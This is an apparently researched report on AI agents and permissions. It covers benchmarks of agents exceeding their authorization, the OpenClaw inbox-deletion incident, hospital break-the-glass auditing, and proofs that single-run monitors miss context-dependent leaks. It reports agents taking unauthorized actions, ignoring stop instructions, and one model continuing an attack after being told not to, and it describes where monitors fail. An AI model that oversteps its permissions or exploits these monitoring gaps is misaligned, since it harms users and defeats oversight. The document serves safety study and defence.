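The payroll agent may see an approval that the monitor doesn't. If the finance director gives permission in an email, the agent reads that email as a tool result, but Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results from its reviewer for coding agents. The agent can also ask the director before it acts, or choose a narrower action that needs no new permission. But developers train agents largely to finish tasks, so an agent may treat a doubtful approval as permission. Two benchmarks from October 2026 measure how well agents stay within their permissions and how often they ask.

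### How often agents exceed their permission

AuthorizationBench, built by Zhang and colleagues, starts from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, the researchers wrote an authorization contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. Under the contract, the agent completed the task but took an action the user hadn't authorized.

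The researchers then produced 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. An agent can complete every task without overreaching, and an AI model playing the user answers any questions the agent asks. Four models attempted the tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools).

The agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. In OpenAI's framework at high effort, the rate was 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.6% for GLM 5.3, the lowest and highest in the test. Across both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached less often in OpenAI's framework (13.5% of runs) than in Anthropic's (18.9%).

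Zhang and colleagues infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. That probably overstates the risk in everyday work, because every task in the study was based on a known failure and contains something that tempts the agent to overreach. But the score counts only the forbidden actions listed in the contract, so it misses any other overreach. The runs also stopped after about five minutes, too soon to show what happens when an agent works for days.

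Agents overreached in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a test of whether they finish their work would not reveal the problem. More reasoning didn't help overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents overreached about as often whether or not the forbidden action did direct harm. In 91 pairs of tasks, the action did direct harm in one version, such as exposing private data, and none in the other. Agents overreached in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, more than a third of the overreach came from tasks in which it did no direct harm.

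Another 87 pairs compared prompt injection with ordinary pressure. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% with ordinary pressure. The ordinary pressures included an old instruction that no longer applied, a forbidden shortcut that took fewer steps than the permitted route, and a person without authority who made an extra step sound reasonable. The accounting firm might mention that also having April's payroll file would save everyone time. A defense against prompt injection wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from sending the file, because the request isn't an attack.

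Users may not catch such mistakes. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated descriptions of ways that agents fail the people who delegate to them, including by overstepping their authority. The failures they rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. The study collected opinions about scenarios and didn't measure what users catch, but its results are a reason to settle permission before the agent acts.

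### Does asking first prevent overreach?

In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 8.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%. Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked first and 21.6% of the others. Asking first was still associated with less overreach after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area.

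This doesn't show that asking caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice, and they might have overreached less in those tasks even without asking. A better test would make the same agents ask in a randomly chosen half of their runs.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It always replied, and it had a precise goal and instructions to refuse every forbidden action. A real finance director may be away, change their mind or approve a request without reading it.

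### Agents ask less when they act

An agent may ask for permission ("May I send the payroll file to the new subcontractor?") or for a fact ("Which of these two payroll files do you mean?"). *DelegationBench* treats these as separate responses, alongside acting and refusing. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action.

The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash in one version and deleting it permanently in the other.

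Three computer science students labeled the scenarios, and they often disagreed. All three chose the same response in 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed in 70, and each chose a different response in seven. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for whether to act and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses. The labels are only a rough guide to what people want, so a model whose choice differs from the label isn't necessarily wrong.

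A crude keyword rule matched the majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models tested. The rule was to ask for information if the text contained certain phrases, ask for permission if a risk word appeared outside the instruction, and otherwise act. Shiva Pochampally, who built the benchmark, wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison isn't fair to the models. In 48 pairs of scenarios, the two versions differed in a fact that should change the decision. The rule's decision changed in only nine pairs, while the models responded to the change as expected in 46% to 71% of them. So a high score doesn't show that a model noticed that fact.

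The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting after the user has either asked for that or asked only for a review of calendar conflicts. When the instruction no longer covered the action, every model's rate of choosing to act fell by at least 78 percentage points. The share of students' votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%, and most students still favored acting in eight of the 12 pairs of this kind. Someone who asks for a calendar review may be happy for the agent to fix the problem it finds.

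The models were less cautious when they had to carry out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Pochampally turned the 48 matched-pair scenarios used for this comparison into tasks with simulated tools, removed the proposed action, and gave the models a way to ask questions. Every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

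The experiment can't show why the models asked less often as agents, because the tasks also used a different response format and never mentioned permission. Sometimes a model may have found another action that needed no approval, but that probably explains only part of the drop, since the models called the originally proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs. A company that tests a model by having it judge proposed actions may therefore overestimate how often it will ask when it is the agent.

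Clear rules made a large difference. When a written policy determined the answer, the three models tested scored between 97.3% and 100%. This score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it should ask. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions. The high scores fit the earlier finding that reviewers in coding agents improve when someone states the limits. However, the policy cases were simple, and Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack on a software maintainer after an explicit instruction not to.

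### What people do when the agent asks

Users could avoid repeated questions by writing rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

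One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | All overreaching actions stopped |
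|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they stopped 20 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action. They also stopped 14.5 points less than the design with an AI model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

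Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. For private information, "never" would have stopped two overreaching actions without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. The rule-writers didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to leave the decision for later.

It is less clear why the rule-writers then approved so much. Those who wrote "never" for an action got no request for it, so the approval rate leaves out some of the strictest participants. But this can't explain the whole difference. Thirty-one of the 35 rule-writers were asked about the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action.

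Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. A user who agrees to buy a lounge pass has now authorized it, even though the original task didn't include one. But the rule-writers also approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had answered "never" to before the day began. The people in the study had no real money or messages at risk, which may have made them more willing to agree.

If we treat the approvals as mistakes, e in the earlier formula for deciding whether to ask is between 0.40 and 0.67. With the illustrative costs used there, asking isn't worthwhile at the rule-writers' 0.67. The AI model in the second group had referred all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 necessary ones to participants. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three necessary actions.

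An agent can reduce this problem by not proposing extras. If it can finish the task within its existing permission, it doesn't need to ask about a lounge pass, and the user has one fewer request to approve out of habit.

Yan also suggests using repeated answers to propose narrower rules. If the finance director keeps approving emails to the audit team, the software could suggest a rule that allows emails to that team but still requires approval for new recipients. The director would have to confirm the rule, because approving several particular files doesn't give permission to send every future file.

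### When an agent loses a limit

An agent can start with the right limit and lose it partway through a job, as seems to have happened with the OpenClaw agent in Summer Yue's inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue blamed that for the loss of the instruction.

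According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue told the agent several times to stop but had to shut it down from the computer it was running on. In the post reproduced by Willison, Yue described being unable to stop it from a phone.

The missing instruction may not fully explain what happened. Yue had earlier tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought one might have remained. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the lost condition accounted for most but not all of the unapproved deletions.

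Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* points out that the limit was part of the main chat, where compaction could remove it. The agent later said it would save the limit as a permanent rule. Doing so at the start would have made the limit harder to lose, but a saved rule is still text that the model may fail to follow. For an important inbox, the software should block deletions until the user approves them, and the user should be able to stop the agent without relying on the model to obey a message.

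The incident also shows why a short trial can mislead. The test inbox never filled the agent's working memory, so the trial couldn't show what would happen when the real inbox did.

### Approvals that arrive through another agent

Suppose a scheduling agent tells the payroll agent that the finance director has approved the email. The scheduling agent has no authority to release payroll data, and it may have misunderstood the director or invented the approval.

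Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and plays a central part in their training. It says that when an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself. Passing an approval down a chain of agents can't expand the authority behind it. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other available information, especially when an action could be harmful or irreversible. More generally, Anthropic wants Claude to stay within the scope of what it has been asked and authorized to do.

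OpenAI (2025) takes a similar approach in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Instructions have different levels of authority depending on their source, and tool outputs have none by default. If the scheduling agent's message reaches the payroll agent as a tool output, the payroll agent should treat it as information rather than an instruction, unless the user or developer has given that source authority. When an agent works on its own, the Model Spec calls for an agreed scope that covers, for example, acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval.

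Agents still have to make some choices that nobody specified. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models working as agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The payroll agent can reasonably choose the email's subject line, but adding a recipient is different because it changes who receives everyone's bank details.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short. Models from both companies overreached in AuthorizationBench. A monitor therefore can't assume that an agent checked a relayed approval just because the agent's developer told it to.

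If the payroll agent treats the message as a report, it can still ask the scheduling agent where the director gave the approval, then look for the original in the ticketing system. If it finds a message from the director that covers this file and recipient, it no longer has to rely on the scheduling agent's report. If it finds nothing, it can ask the director.

### What should an agent store about a grant?

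For each permission it receives, the agent should save the exact words, who gave it and when, and a link to the original. Suppose the finance director writes, "Send the March payroll file to the audit team." A summary such as "director approved payroll emails" would omit the month and the recipient, and the agent might later rely on it to send April's file to someone else.

The agent should also record how it learned of the permission. The director may have written to it directly, another agent may have relayed the approval, or the agent may have inferred permission from a broader request. If it writes only "approved" in its notes for all three, it can't tell later which ones it needs to check.

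The same record should include limits, including conditions such as "wait until I've checked the totals," any expiry date, and anything the director has refused. AuthorizationBench's list of pressures includes old instructions that still seem to apply and conflicts between a standing setting and a current request. Dates and links help the agent notice such conflicts, though someone with authority may still have to settle them. The agent should also record open questions, such as whether the new subcontractor may receive the file, so that it doesn't later treat the lack of an answer as permission.

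This record should sit outside the conversation, where compaction can't shorten it. The software can show the agent the relevant part again after each summary and just before an action that is hard to undo. The agent should then check the original, because the director may have withdrawn permission since the agent wrote the note.

The notes also help the monitor find permission it otherwise couldn't see. When the payroll agent asks to send the email, it can attach the link to the director's approval, and the monitor can fetch the approval directly from the ticketing system instead of trusting the agent's summary. The monitor would still need to verify the grant, for example with a signed record like the one described in the previous section, because an agent that has made a mistake or been misled by a prompt injection could write a false note.

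### When to ask, and what to say

The agent should act without asking if a current grant clearly covers the email. Asking again would waste the director's time and contribute to approval fatigue. If the grant is unclear, the agent should first check its notes and the systems it can search. If the answer isn't there and the task requires the action, it should ask. If the director has already refused, it should look for another way to do the work instead of asking again in different words.

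Suppose the grant covers sending the file to the audit team, but the firm has asked for it to go to the subcontractor. A good question would be: "May I send the March payroll file, which includes everyone's bank details, to the subcontractor at this address? Your approval on Monday covered only the audit team. I can't get the file back once I've sent it." The software should show the full address, taken from the email the agent is about to send.

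In this question, the agent names the action and its consequences, and explains why its existing permission isn't enough. It doesn't tell the director that approval is urgent or expected. The director can answer yes or no, and a yes covers one email.

By contrast, "The subcontractor needs the payroll file. Should I send it now or wait for the corrected version?" mixes permission with timing. If the director answers "yes," the agent doesn't know which option the director chose, and the director may not have noticed that the recipient is new. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally answered the models' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then called the relevant tool 97.5% of the time after simple permission questions, 75.0% after questions that also requested information, 65.0% after questions that offered an alternative, and 33.3% after questions that asked about timing.

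If the agent needs both a fact and permission, it should usually get the fact first. Once it knows which version of the file the director means, it can ask to send that version to the subcontractor.

The agent should also ask early enough for the director to answer. It can prepare the email and continue with other work while it waits, but it shouldn't treat the lack of a reply by the deadline as approval. If the audit can't wait, the agent can contact someone else with the authority to release payroll data.

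## What can be checked after the fact when the records are incomplete?

The payroll agent can usually wait if the finance director doesn't answer, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient often can't wait for someone to approve access to the patient's records. Many hospitals therefore let staff override a refusal by giving a reason, and may review the override later. This is called "break the glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm.

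In the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) contrasts hospitals, which allow doubtful requests, with railway signaling and banking systems, which refuse them. The earlier formula for choosing between allowing and blocking supports the hospitals' approach. If a false block is 50 times as harmful as a miss, a hospital should allow an access unless it is more than 98% sure that the access is unauthorized.

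Hospitals also find it hard to write the rules in advance. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis by Lillian Røstad, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) adds that trainee doctors and medical students can change departments as often as once a week.

### How staff break the glass

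A Portuguese law of 2005 restricts who may see genetic information. To comply, the São João hospital in Porto authorized 11 doctors to open genetic reports. In the system described in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010), anyone else who tries to open one sees a warning that they aren't authorized and that overriding has consequences. The user can back out or give a reason and continue. The system records the attempt either way and emails a weekly summary to the user's superior.

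Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 attempts by users outside the authorized group to open a report between May 2009 and December 2012. The users overrode the refusal 3,071 times (55%) and gave up the other 2,537 times. Some who gave up were probably just curious, but others may have needed the report or mistaken the warning for a software error.

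The authorized group was probably too small, since people outside it made 91% of all attempts. When users wrote their own reason, about half said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One user overrode the refusal 131 times and always chose the reason "I belong or should belong to the authorised group." That may well have been true, but no one can confirm it from the log.

### When exceptions become routine

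Norwegian hospital systems commonly have two overrides, one for emergencies and one for ordinary work that the access rules didn't foresee. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on overrides. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the logs for misuse wasn't feasible because they were too large and too many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

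Hystad reports figures from Røstad's thesis for eight hospitals. In one month, staff used the general override 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record views, and the emergency override only 67 times. A hospital could review 67 cases individually, but reviewing 54,096 at five minutes each would take about 28 people working full-time.

Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts in 2014. Its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, says that none of them systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. The few checks they made were mostly at patients' request. Their systems accepted any word or character as a reason for an override. The office concluded that whether a trust discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance.

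Logging also deters some legitimate access. In a 2011 survey by Økland and colleagues, which Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. These false blocks don't appear in any log because the person never tried to open the record.

Software can reduce the number of cases to review. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million record views against patterns that might indicate snooping. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to department heads. These figures don't show how much snooping the program missed. Reviewers also need guidelines on what may count as unauthorized access. IMY, Sweden's privacy regulator, says log checks are ineffective without them.

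### Looking for an innocent reason

Fabbri and LeFevre's system looks for a recorded reason for each access to a patient's record, so people need to examine only the accesses it can't explain. If Dr. Dave opened Alice's record, for example, the system may find that she had an appointment with him.

An explanation has to be a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the person who opened the record. A nurse's access might be explained by a longer chain, in which the patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr. Dave and the nurse works with him. Alice's appointment with another doctor wouldn't explain why Dr. Dave opened her record, because nothing connects him to that appointment.

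Each type of chain is a template that the system can run on the whole log as a database query. The system finds common templates by searching for chains that explain at least 1% of the accesses it is given. An administrator then reviews the templates.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 users made about 4.5 million accesses to the records of 124,000 patients. A few basic templates explained 90% of the accesses. However, most accesses were repeats, which the system counted as explained because the same person had opened the record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses, largely because hospitals book appointments with doctors and not with the nurses who assist them.

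To fill this gap, the researchers grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' records. One group clearly matched the cancer center and another matched psychiatric care. With these groups, the system explained over 94% of all accesses on the test day. When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the system explained about 73% of first accesses.

If 6% of the week's accesses remained unexplained, there would still be 270,000 to review. Many would be legitimate. A team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital was among the departments with the most unexplained accesses, and the data didn't record why each nurse had treated a patient.

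An access that the system can explain can still be unauthorized. If a nurse looks up a neighbor whom the nurse's own team is treating, the system counts the team's treatment as an explanation, even if the nurse had no part in the neighbor's care. If someone snoops on the same patient twice, the system also counts the first access as an explanation for the second.

The researchers had no confirmed cases of snooping to test against, so they added as many fake accesses as real ones, pairing users and patients at random. These fake accesses should be easier to recognize than a nurse looking up a neighbor's record. Even so, in one setting that used the staff groups, the share of explained accesses that were real fell from about 93% to 66% when they included the laboratory, medication and radiology records.

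A ticket in which the finance director approves sending this file to this recipient would be a good explanation for the payroll email. The company's contract with the accounting firm would not be, because it would explain the unapproved email equally well. A template for repeat actions would be even worse, because it would allow the approved email to be used as an explanation for the unapproved one.

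### Returning the unanswered questions

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) checks a log against a written policy instead of looking for plausible reasons. Its algorithm treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown. A fact may be unknown because it is stored in another system, concerns the future, or needs human judgment. The algorithm fills in the facts that the log settles, simplifies the policy, and returns the part that remains to be checked.

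Suppose the company has a rule for every case in which the agent sends a payroll file f to a recipient r at time t:

internal(r) or [contract(r) and approved(f, r, t) and needed(f, r)]

The agent was allowed to send the file if the recipient works for the company, or if three things are true: the recipient's firm has a contract, the finance director's approval was in force at the time, and the firm needed the file for the audit. The log shows that the agent sent the March file to the firm's audit team on Tuesday at 10 a.m. The company's records show that the recipient is external and that the firm has a contract. The approval isn't in the log, and whether the firm needed the file is a matter of judgment.

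1. The algorithm fills in what it knows: false or [true and approved(March, audit team, Tuesday 10 a.m.) and needed(March, audit team)].
2. It simplifies this to: approved(March, audit team, Tuesday 10 a.m.) and needed(March, audit team).
3. It returns those two questions, and keeps the original rule for any other emails that appear in the log later.

| What the company learns next | What remains to be checked | Result |
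|---|---|---|
| The ticketing system shows an approval from Monday, still in force on Tuesday | Whether the firm needed the file | Open |
| The same, and an auditor confirms that the firm needed the file | Nothing | Rule followed |
| The ticketing system shows nothing, but the director may have approved by phone | Both questions | Open |
| The director confirms that there was no approval | Nothing | Rule broken |
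| The director approves the email on Wednesday | Both questions | Open |

The missing approval is enough to decide the fourth case, so nobody needs to ask about the audit. In the last case, the new approval doesn't help because the rule depends on whether the agent had permission on Tuesday.

The third case is the easiest to get wrong. When the ticketing system shows no approval, the company can conclude that none was given only if it knows that the system contains every approval.

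Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes and that checking the remaining policy gives the same result as checking the original, whatever information arrives later. The main difficulty was handling rules about every possible message, because the number of possible messages is unlimited. Garg and colleagues therefore require rules to be written so that software can list the relevant messages from the log.

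They estimate that the algorithm could settle every basic fact in 17 of the 84 clauses about sharing patient information in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It could settle at least 80% of the facts in each of another 24 clauses. The other 43 would need more human judgment.

The proof assumes that a fact never changes once the log records it as true or false. If an agent falsely notes that the director approved the email, and the company enters the note as a fact, the algorithm won't return any more questions about that approval. The company should therefore enter the agent's claim as unknown until someone finds the original approval. The algorithm also can't reduce the number of approvals that someone has to look up. If the log contains 100 payroll emails and no approvals, it returns at least 100 questions, although someone might be able to answer most of them at once by connecting the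 ticketing system.

### When later review is enough

Later review can replace a check beforehand if someone can undo the action, someone will answer for it, and the missing fact will become available in time. Break-the-glass access to hospital records doesn't meet the first condition, because someone who has seen a diagnosis will still know it after the review. Hospitals accept this risk because refusing a doctor access could be worse. A company has no such reason to let an agent send a payroll file first and justify it later, since an audit can usually wait a few hours.

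#### Can someone undo the action?

Developers can usually reverse a coding agent's edits, and they can restore a deleted file if they review the deletion before the backup expires. If the company holds outgoing emails for an hour so that it can cancel them, a weekly summary like the one in Porto comes too late.

An action can also have effects that outlast it. If an agent changes a price without permission and customers place orders, restoring the old price doesn't cancel the orders.

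#### Will someone answer for it?

The warning in Porto probably worked partly because doctors care about their jobs and reputations, whereas an agent has no job to lose. A warning might still change an agent's behavior, but a company shouldn't rely on that without testing it.

A person, such as the employee who gave the agent the task or the manager who gave it access, therefore has to answer for what it does, and the log has to show who that person is. In two of the four Norwegian trusts, staff had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, which makes it hard to know who opened a record. An agent that logs in as its user causes the same problem.

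Agents also work much faster than doctors, so an agent could override thousands of refusals before anyone reads a weekly summary. The company could limit this by suspending the agent's right to override after, say, three unreviewed overrides. It should also ask for a link to an approval that the reviewer can open, which would be more useful than a written reason alone. Doctors often gave uninformative reasons, but an agent can write a detailed and convincing one every time, whether or not it is true.

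#### Will the missing fact come to light?

Patients in Norway have a right to see who has opened their records, but they have to think to ask. Employees whose details have leaked may never find out, unlike bank customers, who notice missing money.

Someone at the company therefore has to find the answer. Each open question should have a person responsible for it and a deadline. The deadline should be short if the only evidence is a phone call that the director may soon forget. If nobody answers in time, the action should stay marked as unresolved, and the agent shouldn't treat it as a precedent. Even a complete record of one job may not be enough, because some breaches show up only when a reviewer compares several runs.

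### What an agent's log should keep

Hospital logs often omit context that a reviewer needs. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists missing context among the main gaps in early research on auditing these logs. An agent's log should contain enough context for a reviewer to answer the open questions weeks later.

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
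| The exact action, target, recipient and time, taken from the software that carried it out | The agent's own description may be wrong |
| The agent, its user and any agents in between | To find the person who has to answer for the action |
| A link to the grant the agent relied on, and the grant's status at that moment | Someone may have changed or revoked it since |
| What the agent read before acting, including text that compaction later removed | To find a forged invoice or a lost limit |
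| Attempts that the agent abandoned or the monitor blocked | To find rules that stop legitimate work |
| The facts that the monitor couldn't establish | So that nobody later takes "unknown" for "authorized" |
| The previous version of anything the agent changed | To undo the change |

The company should keep this log where the agent can't alter it. The log can include tool results that the monitor never saw, because a reviewer can examine them later without exposing the monitor to prompt injection. If the reviewer is also an AI model, however, instructions planted in those results could mislead it too.

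A log this detailed could leak the payroll data. For the email, the company can store a digital fingerprint of the file instead of another copy. A reviewer may need the actual words of some of what the agent read, so the company should keep that text, restrict who can open it, and record each time someone does.

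## Which breaches stay hidden even from a monitor that sees every grant?

Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it tell colleagues when the user is free or busy. The assistant can read the whole calendar, so it can see why each slot is busy. It has no permission to share those reasons, and it never mentions them. But it offers one free slot when the user has an ordinary meeting that morning and a different one when the user has a confidential interview. A colleague who notices the pattern can work out when the user is holding interviews.

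Each message looks proper by itself, because it goes to the right person and contains only a time when the user is free. A monitor could check it against a signed, current grant and find nothing wrong. But the permission limits what the assistant's choice may depend on, and a monitor can't tell from a single message what the choice depended on.

The payroll agent could cause a similar breach. Suppose the finance director lets it choose 20 employees' records for the accounting firm to examine. The choice shouldn't depend on who has complained about their pay, but almost any list of 20 names would look acceptable.

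### A rule about two runs

Pandey and colleagues use the scheduling example and express its rule by comparing two runs of the agent, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here, "low" is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and "hi" is the sensitive context, which is the full calendar. D reduces that context to what the purpose lets the agent use, which is whether each slot is free. "Obs" is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the parts that matter, such as the slots it offers and any reasons it gives. So if two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the agent must offer the same slots in both, regardless of why the other slots are busy.

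The researchers wrote software that searches for the shortest breach of such a rule by running two copies of a simple model side by side. In the scheduling breach, both copies collect the calendar, summarize it and report a slot. The assistant offers slot 10 if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview.

Choosing D and α can take a lot of judgment. For example, if the user is happy for the assistant to leave travel time after meetings outside the office, D has to include where each meeting takes place.

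### What a monitor can observe

Pandey and colleagues arrange monitors on a ladder, where each level can observe everything the levels below it can, and more. They place six existing safeguards on the ladder, including CaMeL, which tracks where data came from.

| Level | What the monitor can also observe | What it can now catch | Safeguards at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing beyond the agent's outward behavior | None of these breaches | A person approving each tool call |
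| P1 | An estimate of what the user wants | Actions outside the task | Task Shield |
| P2 | Labels for data and purpose | Use of data labeled for another purpose | |
| P3 | Where data came from | Output based on forbidden sources | RTBAS |
| P4 | Consent for each action | A disclosure without consent | |
| P5 | Delegated authority and whether it is still valid | Use of authority that nobody has rechecked | CaMeL |
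| P5+ | Running totals | Disclosures that together exceed the consent | |
| P6 | Movement of data between domains | Labeled data reaching someone who shouldn't have it, with some false alarms | Fides, SAFEFLOW |
| P7 | Other runs of the agent | Choices that depend on forbidden context | None |

At P6, a monitor can see the user's consent and any delegated authority, and it can track sensitive data by its label. It still misses the scheduling leak because no labeled data reaches the message, which contains only a free slot.

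The researchers classified the safeguards from their published designs, giving each the benefit of the doubt, and didn't run them. Bugs could make a real product catch fewer breaches than the table suggests, but fixing those bugs wouldn't let it catch the scheduling leak. To do that, it would also have to compare runs or accept false alarms.

### Why a monitor of single runs misses the breach

Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor can't detect any breach of this kind if it judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm. For any run the monitor might flag, such as the one in which the assistant offers slot 11, there could be an assistant that only ever produces that run. This assistant follows the rule, because the rule compares runs and a run always matches itself. Flagging the run would therefore be a false alarm. This holds for every run, so the monitor can never flag anything,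 however capable it is.

The ideas behind this proof are much older than AI agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only rules that each run keeps or breaks regardless of other runs. Access control is such a rule, but a limit on information flow isn't, because whether a secret affected an output depends partly on what the output would have been in other runs.

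*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a "hyperproperty" as a rule about a system's whole set of runs. One example is a one-second limit on a service's average response time across all runs. A slow run doesn't break this rule if such runs are rare, so nobody can check the rule by looking at one run.

Pandey and colleagues applied these results to agents' permissions and worked out that the problem arises only if the agent has some freedom in what it discloses after the purpose and the permitted context are fixed. If the company's policy dictates which slot to offer, a monitor can check a single run.

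The theorem also depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant's log contains the sentence "The user has an interview, so I'll offer slot 11." Most people would want a monitor to flag that, but the definition counts the flag as a false alarm, because an assistant that only ever produced this run would still follow the rule. So the theorem rules out a perfect monitor of single runs, but not one that finds useful evidence and is sometimes wrong.

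Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how much a single run can reveal. Let P₀ be the distribution of what the monitor sees when the agent behaves properly, and P₁ the distribution when it leaks. The monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of proper runs it allows and the share of leaks it blocks. Its highest possible value is:

½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

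Suppose a proper assistant offers slots 10 and 11 equally often, while a leaky one offers slot 11 when there is an interview and slot 10 when there isn't. If there is an interview half the time, the leaky assistant also offers the two slots equally often. The total variation distance (TV) between their offers is then 0, and a monitor that sees only the offered slot can do no better than guess. If there is an interview 80% of the time, TV is 0.3 and the monitor's best possible accuracy rises to 65%.

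### Judges shown one run and two

Pandey and colleagues tested nine models as judges on ten versions of the scheduling leak, three times each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight of them blocked nothing in their 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious breach, an injected instruction to forward data to an outsider, every time, so they weren't simply approving everything.

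When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them, now including Kimi, caught the breach in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17. However, the researchers report no results for innocent pairs of runs, and a judge that objected to every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

Xu's experiments do include innocent cases. They involve a service that handles several customers' requests at once and sometimes gives one customer another's data, such as a delivery address. To check a reply, the monitor can change the other customer's data and repeat the request. If the address in the reply changes, it came from the wrong customer.

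| What the monitor has | Balanced accuracy without a rule for comparing | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

*Averages for nine models in the first two rows and six in the last.*

In the one-run case with a rule, the monitor had to predict the second run and compare its prediction with the real reply. It did no better than chance. The models mostly repeated the value they had just seen, and their prediction matched the real second run only 1.2% of the time. Having a monitor reason more about what the agent would otherwise have done is therefore a poor substitute for running the agent again.

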